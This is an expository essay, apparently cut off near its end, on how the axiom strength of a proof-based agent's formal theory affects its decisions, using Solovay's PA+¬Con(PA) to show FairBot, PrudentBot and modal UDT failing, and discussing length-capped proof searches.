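# Choosing the axiom strength for agents that act on their own proofs

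## Proof-based agents and the ways a theory can be wrong

A proof-based agent is a theoretical model of a decision-maker that takes an action only after finding a proof, in a fixed formal theory, that the action meets its criterion. The theory is a set of axioms with rules of inference that a computer can check. The agent acts only on the theory's theorems, so this base theory plays the role that beliefs play in other models of rational choice. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed such models around 2013 to study agents that rewrite their own code or build other agents to carry on their goals. Later work has turned to more familiar kinds of agent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), for example, examines when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. The role of the axioms is still easiest to see in the proof-based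 models.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment. They argue that it is still worth studying because it suits reasoning about source code, and because a self-improving system would probably use it if it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version.

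The designer of a proof-based agent has to choose its axioms. With too few, the agent proves too little to act. Adding axioms lets it prove more, but may also let it prove something false. The best-known failure is contradiction, because a contradictory theory proves every sentence. A theory without contradictions can still prove falsehoods, and this failure is much harder to notice.

### Two agents that act on proofs

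Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed the simpler design in 2013. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, restates their criterion in one line. Write S for the agent's theory, a for the sentence "the agent takes action a", and G for the sentence that the agent reaches its goal. Then, for every action a open to the agent,

a ⟹ S ⊢ a → G

where ⊢ means "proves". In words, the agent takes a only if S proves that taking a brings about the goal. Fallenstein's smallest example has two actions, 0 and 1, and a goal that the agent reaches exactly when it takes action 1. There the required theorem is trivial. The sentence a is about the agent's own program (it is the arithmetical sentence that this program halts and returns a). That looks circular, but a program can contain a complete description of itself by a standard trick called quining.

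A proof of a → G helps because the agent takes the action once it finds the proof, which makes the sentence a true. If the implication is also true, G follows. Whether G holds therefore depends on whether the implication S proves is true.

The criterion concerns only the action the agent actually takes. Vladimir Slepnev designed an agent that instead looks for a theorem "if I take a, my utility is n" for every action, then takes the action with the highest n. Offered a choice between 5 and 10, such an agent might prove "if I take 10, I get 1" and so take 5. Taking 5 makes that implication true, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. Slepnev constructed an agent that makes this mistake while using a sound theory, so an agent with a bad criterion can choose badly even when its theorems are true. An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by applying a sensible criterion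 to false theorems.

Fallenstein and Soares call their own design the suggester-verifier. The agent makes one observation o and chooses one action a, each from a finite set. A function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of taking a after observing o. A fallback policy assigns a default action to each observation ("do nothing" would serve), and a separate program, the suggester, tries to improve on it. The suggester returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof, in some theory T, of the target theorem

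EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).

The agent checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action. The design closely resembles the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

This design is attractive because nobody has to trust the suggester. Whatever it suggests, the agent should do at least as well as the fallback policy, because either the agent took the fallback action or T proves the inequality. But a proved inequality could still be false if T proves false statements, and Fallenstein and Soares say the guarantee holds only "as long as we believe that the theorems of T are actually true".

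Consistency would not be enough, because a consistent T could still prove a false inequality between two expected utilities, and the agent would then take an action worse than its fallback. The agent checks only that the proof is valid, meaning that the inequality follows from the axioms of T. It holds EU only as a definition in the language of set theory, so it never calculates and compares the two expected utilities, and none of its calculations would contradict the proof.

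### Numbers, programs and levels of sentences

A theory can be consistent and still wrong. The examples come from arithmetic, because programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and each string can be coded as a natural number.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* presents PA as starting from seven simple axioms about zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication. These seven form a weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds induction: for every formula φ, if φ holds of 0, and φ(x) always implies φ(x + 1), then φ holds of every number. This adds infinitely many axioms, one per formula, but a program can recognise them. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is far stronger than PA and more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics.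 It treats natural numbers as sets of a particular kind, so every sentence of arithmetic can be translated into it. PA is about as strong as ZFC without the axiom that an infinite set exists.

The ordinary natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, each finitely many steps from 0. The axioms of PA are true of these numbers, but they also hold in structures that contain other objects. To see this, add to PA a new name c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. Any one proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number satisfies those few, so no proof reaches a contradiction. The new theory is therefore consistent, and every consistent first-order theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. In a model of this theory, c names a nonstandard number, an object that comes after all the ordinary numbers in a structure that satisfies the axioms of PA. No first-order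 axioms can exclude nonstandard numbers. Soundness concerns only the ordinary numbers, so a theory is sound if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true of them. This is the right notion of truth for an agent because a program that halts does so after an ordinary number of steps.

Logicians sort arithmetical sentences by form, and three forms matter most here. Each has a natural example about programs.

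- An existence claim (Σ1) is a sentence that some number passes a mechanical check. "This program halts" is one, because it amounts to "for some number t, the program has stopped after t steps". A particular t that makes the claim true is a witness.
- A universal claim (Π1) is a sentence that every number passes a mechanical check, such as "this program never halts".
- A totality claim (Π2) is a sentence that for every input some number passes a mechanical check, such as "this program halts on every input".

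Further alternations of "some" and "every" give higher levels. "Some program on this infinite list halts on every input" is Σ3, since it means that some program, on every input, halts after some number of steps. Its negation, "every program on this list runs forever on some input", is Π3.

PA proves every true existence claim of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". Suppose a program halts after 4,217 steps. The run is a finite calculation, and PA's axioms are enough to carry out each step, so PA proves that the program has stopped after 4,217 steps and hence that it halts. This property is called Σ1-completeness, and even Q has it. By the same kind of calculation, PA proves the result of any single mechanical check, whether it passes or fails.

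Σ1-completeness gives no assurance in the other direction. It means that the theory misses no halting program. It does not mean that a program halts whenever the theory proves that it does, because a proof of an existence claim need not supply a witness. (For universal claims matters are easier: a counterexample would itself be provable, so a consistent theory containing PA proves no false ones.)

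A theory T is consistent exactly when a program that checks all possible proofs in T one by one, and halts if it reaches a proof of 0 = 1, never halts. Con(T) is the universal claim, written as a sentence of arithmetic, that this program never halts. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T does not prove Con(T) if T is consistent, has axioms that a program can recognise, and contains a modest amount of arithmetic. PA contains more than enough arithmetic. Löb's theorem, a stronger related result, is the main obstacle for agents that build successors.

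The second incompleteness theorem allows other theories to prove Con(PA), as ZFC does. A proof of Con(T) inside T would be weak evidence that T is consistent because, as the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

In September 2004 Matt Insall asked, as an exercise on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence. The set theorist Robert Solovay replied with a one-line example in *PA is consistent* (2004). He took PA and added the axiom that PA is inconsistent, which gives the theory PA + ¬Con(PA).

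PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, even though its new axiom is the claim that some number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1. If PA and ¬Con(PA) together led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove Con(PA), and by Gödel's second theorem PA would then be inconsistent. But PA is consistent, since its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers.

PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a false statement about the program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1. The theory proves that the program halts, but PA is consistent, so no ordinary number codes such a proof and the program runs forever. The theory also proves its own inconsistency, because any proof in PA is also a proof in the larger theory.

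The theory that adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent does not contradict itself. Whether a particular number, say 12, codes a proof of 0 = 1 is a mechanical check, so PA proves that 12 does not, and it proves the same for every other number. The larger theory keeps all these theorems and adds the claim that some number does code such a proof. Contradicting that claim would take a single proof that rules out all numbers at once. A proof has finitely many lines, so it can't check every number in turn, and the theory has no finite argument that covers them all. In any model of the theory, the number that supposedly codes the proof is nonstandard.

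A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some arithmetical property P, it proves separately that each ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on) satisfies P, but also proves that some number fails P. A theory is ω-consistent if there is no such P.

Testing does not expose the error. An examiner could run the search program for a billion steps and find that every step matches what PA + ¬Con(PA) proves about it, because the theory is right about every mechanical check on every particular number. Its only mistake is the claim that the search eventually ends, which no finite run can refute.

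For readers who doubt that PA is consistent, Solovay points out that Q can replace PA throughout. The argument then goes through in primitive recursive arithmetic, a system so weak that logicians use it as the standard for finitary reasoning. Stronger theories can also be wrong in this way. If ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), which proves everything that ZFC proves but also proves a false statement about a search program of the same kind.

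### Four properties in order

A designer might ask for any of four properties in a base theory. From weakest to strongest, they are consistency, Σ1-soundness (also called 1-consistency), ω-consistency and soundness. Σ1-soundness rules out theories that prove false existence claims, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does. In the table, ω-Con(PA) is the arithmetical sentence expressing that PA is ω-consistent.

| Property | What a theory with this property never proves | Level of the sentence that expresses it | A theory that has it but lacks the next |
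|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A contradiction | Π1 | PA + ¬Con(PA) |
| Σ1-sound | A false existence claim | Π2 | PA + "PA is not Σ1-sound" |
| ω-consistent | "Some number fails P", while proving of each number that it satisfies P | Π3 | PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) |
| Sound | Any false arithmetical sentence | No arithmetical formula defines it | |

For theories that contain PA, each property implies the one above it in the table. A sound theory is ω-consistent because if it proves P of each number, then P is true of every number, and the theory cannot prove that some number fails P. An ω-consistent theory is Σ1-sound because a theory that proves a false existence claim is ω-inconsistent. Every number fails the claim's check, and PA proves this for each number separately. A Σ1-sound theory is consistent because an inconsistent theory proves all existence claims, including false ones.

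The theory that separates Σ1-soundness from ω-consistency repeats Solovay's trick one level up. It uses a program W that takes a number n and checks whether n codes a proof in PA of an existence claim. If not, W halts at once. If so, W tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a witness. PA is sound, so every such search succeeds and W halts on every input. The theory is PA plus the false axiom that W runs forever on some input, which is equivalent to "PA is not Σ1-sound". This theory is ω-inconsistent because, for each n, "W halts on n" is a true existence claim and PA proves it.

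Yet the new theory proves no false existence claim. Suppose it proved a false existence claim E. Then PA + ¬E would prove that W halts on every input, which means that every existence claim provable in PA has a witness. Inside PA + ¬E, one could then argue that if PA + ¬E were inconsistent, PA would prove E, so E would have a witness, contradicting ¬E. PA + ¬E would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. But it is consistent, because ¬E and the axioms of PA are all true.

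A theory is Σm-sound if every Σm sentence it proves is true. *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (Salehi, 2022) shows that for every m, some Σm-sound theory is ω-inconsistent, so requiring soundness at a higher level does not rule out ω-inconsistency. The paper also gives a rather natural way for ω-inconsistency to arise. Theories weaker than PA that allow induction only for simple formulas do not prove induction for more complicated ones, so one can add the negation of induction for such a formula φ without contradiction. The new theory proves φ(0) and proves that φ(n) implies φ(n+1) for every n. It therefore proves φ of each number, but it also proves that some number fails φ. PA already contains every instance of induction, so this construction does not work for PA.

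The literature uses "n-consistent" in two senses. In the modern sense, a theory is n-consistent if it is consistent together with every true Πn sentence, which is equivalent to Σn-soundness. *Godel-Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2015) uses an older sense, which restricts the definition of ω-consistency to formulas of a given level. The older sense is equivalent to Σn-soundness for n up to 2 but weaker from 3 onwards, so a theorem about "3-consistent" theories may establish less than it seems to.

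Gödel introduced ω-consistency in 1931 as a "purely formal and much weaker" replacement for soundness, but Salehi observes that Gödel never showed why it is weaker. The earliest printed proof that Salehi knows of is in a 1955 review by Georg Kreisel.

The proof starts from the fact that adding a true Σ3 sentence to an ω-consistent theory T leaves it ω-consistent. Such a sentence σ has the form "for some k and every y, θ(k, y)", where each θ(k, y) is an existence claim. Since σ is true, we can fix a k for which θ(k, y) holds for every y, and PA proves θ(k, 0), θ(k, 1) and so on. But ¬σ implies that θ(k, y) fails for some y, so T + ¬σ is ω-inconsistent. Daniel Isaacson proved that, for any sentence, at least one of the sentence and its negation can be added to an ω-consistent theory without making it ω-inconsistent. Since adding ¬σ makes T ω-inconsistent, T + σ is ω-consistent.

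Kreisel uses Gödel's self-referential device to build a Σ3 sentence κ that PA proves equivalent to "PA + κ is ω-inconsistent". If κ were true, PA + κ would be ω-inconsistent by this equivalence, but it would also be ω-consistent, because adding a true Σ3 sentence to PA gives an ω-consistent theory. So κ is false, and by the equivalence PA + κ is ω-consistent even though it has a false axiom. Salehi also shows that PA proves κ equivalent to ¬ω-Con(PA), so PA + κ is the same theory as PA + ¬ω-Con(PA). Barkley Rosser had already shown in 1937 that, in general, if T is ω-consistent, so is T + ¬ω-Con(T).

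The logician Craig Smoryński found ω-consistency "pointless", and Rosser had indeed made it unnecessary for Gödel's original purpose by showing in 1936 that a consistent theory of this kind always has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. But ω-consistency still matters for an agent that acts on theorems, because it limits which false sentences the agent's theory can prove. Salehi derives from the fact about Σ3 sentences that an ω-consistent theory proves no false Π3 sentence. Every existence, universal or totality claim it proves is therefore true, and its errors can begin only at Σ3. The false axiom of PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) is a Σ3 sentence. It states that there is a property P such that PA proves that some number fails P and, for every number n, PA has a proof that n satisfies P. An agent using this theory would never wrongly conclude that a program halts, or that it halts on every input,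 but it could wrongly conclude that an infinite list of programs contains one that halts on every input.

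## What an agent does when its theory proves a false existence claim

Solovay's theory T = PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves a false existence claim, that there is a proof of a contradiction in PA. An agent that acts on T's theorems can still use everything PA proves, so it does well on many tasks. It goes wrong when its choice depends on whether some search succeeds.

The most harmful consequence of the false axiom is that, according to T, every search for a T-proof succeeds. T proves its own inconsistency, and everything follows from a contradiction, so for every sentence φ, T proves "T proves φ". But T is consistent, so there are many sentences φ that it does not prove, and for each of them "T proves φ" is a false theorem of T.

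Four agents illustrate the consequences. The last three come from published work, as do the theorems about how they behave in a sound theory. Their failures with T are not in the papers, but follow from applying the published definitions to T. To begin with, the agents' proof searches have no length limit. A real program would never finish such a search if no proof existed, so these agents have an oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether a proof exists.

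### Waiting for a program that never halts

Suppose an agent can, on any day, either wait or take a payoff of 5, which ends the game. A program searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, one step per day. If the program halts, the agent receives 10. The agent waits as long as T proves that the program halts, and otherwise takes the 5.

T's extra axiom is that the program halts, so the agent finds a proof of this almost immediately and waits. The next day the program has not halted, but T still proves that it halts on some later day, so the agent waits again. The same happens every day, even though T proves for each n that the program is still running on day n. The program never halts, and the agent ends up with nothing, although it could have had 5 on any day.

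The suggester-verifier, which departs from its fallback policy only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good, makes the same mistake in a single step. If we divide the payoffs by 10 to fit its scale from 0 to 1, and its fallback is to take the money at once, the fallback is worth 0.5. The expected utility of waiting is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it does not. T proves that this utility is 1, and therefore that waiting is at least as good as the fallback. The agent verifies the proof and gives up 0.5 for an option worth 0.

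Any theory that proves a false existence claim has this problem, since the program could just as well search for a witness to that claim. An agent that demanded a witness, here the particular day on which the program halts, would take the 5. (Endless delay also occurs in the procrastination paradox, a puzzle about agents that trust their successors.)

### FairBot cooperates with a defector

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, both might get 2 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player then scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a single round of this game between programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier work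 had shown that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself, but such a program defects against an opponent whose code differs by a single comment. FairBot instead cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a theory containing PA proves "if this theory proves φ, then φ", it also proves φ. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves that if φ has a proof in PA, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes φ true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ, so both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result.

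Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent does too. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, assumes only that PA is right about the outputs of the programs in question. T does not meet even this narrower condition.

Suppose FairBot searches for proofs in T instead of PA, and its opponent, TrapBot, cooperates if and only if T proves 0 = 1. T proves that T proves 0 = 1, so T proves that TrapBot cooperates. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. But T is consistent, so it doesn't prove 0 = 1, and TrapBot defects. FairBot gets 0 and TrapBot gets 3.

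TrapBot is contrived, but opponents with a more sensible purpose exploit FairBot in the same way. For example, an opponent might cooperate only if PA proves that its partner meets some standard. T proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that PA proves everything, including that the partner meets the standard. T thus proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot always cooperates with it. If PA does not actually prove that FairBot meets the standard, the opponent defects.

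Many test matches would not reveal the fault. T never proves that an unconditional defector cooperates, so FairBot correctly defects against it. Against a copy of itself, FairBot finds a proof that the copy cooperates, and the copy does cooperate. Barasz and colleagues remark that a FairBot using PA + ¬Con(PA) cooperates with one using PA + Con(PA), although the two theories contradict each other. The Löb argument for this pair uses only PA, which both theories contain.

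### PrudentBot spares an unconditional cooperator

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

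CooperateBot fails the test about DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3. If the theories are sound, PrudentBot is unexploitable, and it cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

PrudentBot's test about DefectBot needs the stronger theory, PA + Con(PA). FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. There would be one if PA were inconsistent, which PA cannot rule out but PA + Con(PA) can. A PrudentBot that used PA for both tests would no longer cooperate with its copies.

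Replacing PA with T also replaces PA + Con(PA) with T + Con(T). T proves ¬Con(T), so T + Con(T) is inconsistent and proves everything, including that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. Every opponent therefore passes PrudentBot's test for defection against DefectBot. PrudentBot then behaves exactly like FairBot and gets 2 from CooperateBot instead of 3. It also becomes exploitable, because TrapBot passes both of its tests and then defects.

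T is right about CooperateBot and never proves that CooperateBot defects against anyone. But T refutes Con(T), so a designer who knows that T is consistent and adds the true sentence Con(T) to its axioms makes the theory inconsistent.

Repairing only the stronger theory helps in part. Suppose PrudentBot uses T for the test about itself and PA + Con(PA) for the test about DefectBot. It then defects against CooperateBot again. TrapBot still exploits it, because T still proves that TrapBot cooperates, and PA + Con(PA) correctly proves that TrapBot defects against DefectBot. (By a formalised version of Gödel's second theorem, PA + Con(PA) proves that T is consistent.)

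FairBot can fail if its theory proves any false existence claim, because an opponent can make its own cooperation depend on that claim. The PrudentBot argument requires the stronger condition that the theory proves its own inconsistency.

### Vacuous proofs and the chicken rule

Slepnev's design compares actions through theorems of the form "if I take action a, I get u". A theory that proves "I do not take a" also proves every such implication about a, whatever the value of u. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, calls such theorems spurious counterfactuals. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose a whole policy for responding to observations. The agents here are simplified versions that take one action.)

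Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that goes wrong with a sound theory. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A separate program looks for a proof of the sentence "taking action 1 yields 5, and not taking it yields at most 5". If it finds one, it passes the proof to the agent, which checks it and takes action 1. The sentence is then true, because the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, and the half about not taking it holds vacuously. The theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem the sentence is provable, and the agent gets 5. Slepnev adds that this can happen by accident. If the option worth 10 involves a long computation, the proof in its favour becomes longer, but the spurious proof stays about the same length, so a search that favours short proofs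 may find the spurious one first.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing outcomes, the agent checks for each action whether its theory proves that the agent does not take it. If the theory proves this, the agent immediately takes that action. The rule never triggers in a sound theory, because if the theory proved that the agent does not take an action, the agent would take it and the theory would have proved a falsehood. A sound theory therefore cannot prove an implication beginning "if I take this action" merely by refuting its first half.

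Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes an agent that follows the chicken rule. Slepnev originally wrote that a theory which triggered the rule would be inconsistent, but changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader objected. The correction matters because T is consistent and triggers the rule.

Another remedy is to search for proofs about the best outcomes first. The agent modal UDT first looks for a proof that some action yields the best possible outcome, then for a proof that some action yields the next best, and so on, and it acts on the first proof it finds. Benson-Tilsen analyses a related agent, which stores the first implication it finds for each action and then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. The only search order that guarantees this agent the best available payoff starts, for every action, with an outcome at least as good as any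 possible one. Benson-Tilsen regards this as a form of the chicken rule. If the agent found a spurious proof that action a yields the best outcome, it would take a, and the proved implication would then be false unless a really did yield that outcome.

Both remedies fail with T. Suppose modal UDT has three actions, which yield 5, 0 and 10 respectively. The agent first looks for a proof of "if I take action 1, I get 10", then tries the same sentence for action 2 and then for action 3, before it turns to lower outcomes.

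With PA as its theory, the agent gets 10. If PA proved the sentence about action 1, the agent would take action 1 and get 5, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The same goes for action 2. The sentence about action 3 is true and easy to prove, so the agent proves it and takes action 3.

With T the agent gets 0:

1. T proves that every search for a T-proof succeeds. In particular, it proves that the search for "if I take action 1, I get 10" succeeds, and hence that the agent takes action 1.
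2. In reality this search fails. T proves that the agent takes action 1 and that action 1 pays 5. If T also proved that taking action 1 yields 10, it would contradict itself, and T is consistent.
3. The agent moves on to "if I take action 2, I get 10". T proves that the agent takes action 1 and so does not take action 2, which makes this implication vacuously provable. The agent finds the proof, takes action 2 and gets 0.

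The agent never reaches the true sentence about action 3.

The chicken rule also leads to action 2. The agent first checks whether T proves that it does not take action 1. T proves that this check succeeds, and so that the agent takes action 1. T is consistent, so it does not also prove that the agent does not take action 1, and the check fails. The agent then checks whether T proves that it does not take action 2. T does prove this, so the agent takes action 2. This argument does not depend on the payoffs, so an agent that uses T and follows the chicken rule takes the second action on its list in every problem.

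Slepnev's own test case, a version of Newcomb's problem, shows how much an agent can lose this way. A predictor puts 1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Another box always holds 1,000. Action 1 is to take only the closed box, and action 2 is to take both. In Slepnev's version, the predictor is always right because it runs the agent's own program. An agent with a sound theory takes action 1 and gets 1,000,000, while an agent with T takes action 2 and gets 1,000. The agent with T would also get 1,000,000 if it checked the actions in the opposite order, but only by luck.

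Strengthening the theory during the search doesn't help either. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version of modal UDT. After each failed search, the agent moves to a stronger theory that includes the consistency of the previous one, so later searches can use the failure of earlier ones. In the three-action problem, an escalating agent that starts from T fails to find a proof about action 1, as before, and moves to T + Con(T). This theory proves everything, so the agent takes action 2.

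### Capping the proof searches

Now suppose that all agents and opponents search only proofs of at most k symbols. There are finitely many such proofs, so checking them all is a finite calculation. T proves the correct result of this calculation and, because it is consistent, does not also prove an incorrect one. T still proves that a T-proof of 0 = 1 exists, but for each k it also proves that no such proof has k symbols or fewer. Its false existence claim therefore does not lead it to prove anything false about the result of a capped search.

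This repairs FairBot. A capped TrapBot defects, and T proves that it defects and does not prove that it cooperates, so FairBot defects too. The same argument covers every opponent that returns an answer. If the opponent defects, PA proves that it does, so a consistent theory containing PA never proves that it cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) derives the unexploitability of a capped FairBot, which it calls DupocBot, from the soundness of the bot's theory, but consistency is enough when the opponent always returns an answer.

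The cap has to apply to both players. T's proof that the uncapped TrapBot cooperates is short, so capping only FairBot's search would not stop FairBot from cooperating. Without an oracle, the uncapped TrapBot never returns an answer, and if the rules count that as defection, it still exploits FairBot.

Two capped FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. Most expected each program to search up to its limit, find nothing and defect.

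Critch proves that they cooperate if k is large enough, using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the theory proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. How fast f has to grow depends on how many symbols the theory needs to prove that a proof of a given length exists. If that number is proportional to the length of the proof, as Critch expects for practical systems, f only has to outgrow the logarithm of k.

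For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with cap k cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each program finds it and cooperates, so f(k) = k meets the condition. The theorem also applies to T, which extends PA by a single axiom, so T proves p(k) for every large k. Because p(k) concerns a finite calculation, a consistent theory proves it only if it is true. Capped FairBots that use T therefore cooperate with each other when k is large.

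Duclaux and colleagues have since used the proof assistant Lean to check the argument for a particular system based on PA. They proved a weaker bound on the resources needed to confirm proofs, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it suffices. The theorem gives no usable value for the threshold. Levine lists as an open problem how long the proofs guaranteed by Löb's theorem have to be, and suggests computing the smallest k at which two particular agents cooperate.

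Capping the length of proofs is not enough to fix PrudentBot. T + Con(T) is still inconsistent, and its proof of a contradiction is short, so every opponent would still pass the test about DefectBot. But the cap also lets PrudentBot use T for both tests. It needed Con(T) to prove that an unlimited search fails, but T alone proves that a particular capped search fails. CooperateBot does not defect against DefectBot, and T never proves that it does, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3 again.

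In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell asked whether a capped PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that uses a single theory and a single cap k for both tests. It defects against CooperateBot for all large k, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with its copies. To cooperate with them, it would have to prove, within k symbols, that another search of up to k symbols fails. The theory proves every such failure, but the proof may be longer than k symbols.

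Duclaux and colleagues show that a true statement about what a program does can have no proof within the program's search limit. Their example program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Any such proof would make the program cooperate, so its conclusion would be false. A sound theory therefore has no such proof, and the program defects. PrudentBot's case depends on the open question of whether a theory can prove, in about n symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length n. If it can't, two PrudentBots with equal caps on proof length may defect against each other, and the only remedy is a larger cap for the test about DefectBot.

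A cap also solves the problem for the agent with three actions. Its run is now a finite calculation, so T proves which action it takes and what that action yields. If the agent found a proof that action 1 yields 10, it would take action 1, and T would also prove that it got 5, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out action 2. The agent therefore takes action 3, provided the cap is high enough to allow the easy proof that action 3 yields 10. The capped chicken rule never triggers, because any proof that triggered it would contradict T's proof of what the agent then does.

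*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* objects that a length cap is "a magic constant in the code" that the agent can't work out from the decision problem alone. Caps also don't remove every spurious proof. In Slepnev's example of the agent that settles for 5, the theory is sound and every program halts, so the agent needs a better way of searching rather than better axioms.

Capping the proof searches does not help the waiting agent, because T proves in a few lines that the program it is waiting for halts, and the agent finds that proof under any reasonable cap. The limit would have to be on the program's running time. If the agent received 10 only if the program halted within 1,000 days, T would prove that it does not, and the agent would take the 5. Without such a deadline, the payoff depends on an existence claim that no finite calculation refutes, so T can prove the claim and still be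 consistent.

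## Which goals need more than consistency

The agent that waits for a program to halt goes wrong with PA + ¬Con(PA) because its choice depends on an existence claim. The same theory is harmless for an agent whose only goal is that a valve, run by a known program, never opens, because if the theory proves that the valve never opens, then it never does. How sound a base theory has to be depends on the logical form of the goal, and a designer can usually tell what is required from how the goal uses "some" and "every".

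### Universal goals need only consistency

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent takes action a only if its theory S proves a → G, where G is the sentence that the agent reaches its goal. If the agent is an ordinary program and takes action a, then the sentence that it does so is a true existence claim, which S proves by Σ1-completeness. S therefore also proves G. The agent can miss its goal only if G is a false theorem of S, so S needs to be sound only for sentences of G's form.

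If S is consistent, contains PA and proves a universal claim G, "every number passes check C", then G is true. If G were false, some number k would fail the check. Running the check on k is a finite calculation, so PA would prove that k fails, and so would S. But S also proves that every number passes, including k, so S would be inconsistent.

If S is consistent and proves G, then G is true, even if the proof uses a false axiom such as ¬Con(PA) or an axiom of set theory that nobody is sure of. A designer whose goals are all universal claims can therefore choose very strong axioms and only has to avoid contradictions. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of such a goal and uses it to build chains of theories for successors. If the world is computable, only a bounded amount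 of computation can happen before time t, so a mechanical check can determine whether the world has survived until then.

### The general rule

Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, state a rule that covers the higher levels. Let T be any theory that contains elementary arithmetic, a weak part of PA. For each n, these three properties are equivalent:

- T is n-consistent, meaning that it is consistent with every true Πn sentence.
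- T is Σn-sound.
- T is Πn+1-sound.

To prove this, suppose T proves a false Πn+1 sentence. The sentence has the form "every x satisfies σ(x)", where σ is at level Σn, and some number k does not satisfy σ. Then ¬σ(k) is a true Πn sentence, but T proves σ(k), so T is not n-consistent. Hence every n-consistent theory is Πn+1-sound. A Πn+1-sound theory is also Σn-sound, because putting an unused "for every x" in front of a Σn sentence makes it a Πn+1 sentence. If T contradicts a true Πn sentence, it proves the negation of that sentence, which is a false Σn sentence. So every Σn-sound theory is n-consistent.

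For n = 0, the relevant true sentences state the results of finite calculations. PA proves all of them, so any consistent theory that contains PA is consistent with them. Salehi and Seraji therefore list consistency as Σ0-soundness, and the result about universal claims then follows from the rule.

Consistency is enough to guarantee that any Π1 sentence the agent proves is true. Σ1 and Π2 sentences require Σ1-soundness, and Σ2 and Π3 sentences require Σ2-soundness. ω-consistency rules out false Π3 theorems, so it is enough for all of these.

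### Goals for a system that keeps running

Many goals concern a system that runs indefinitely, such as an operating system or the controller of an industrial plant. Suppose the agent and its environment together form one program, which the base theory describes correctly. Then a finite calculation gives the system's state at any time t, and a goal about its whole future can be written as a sentence of arithmetic.

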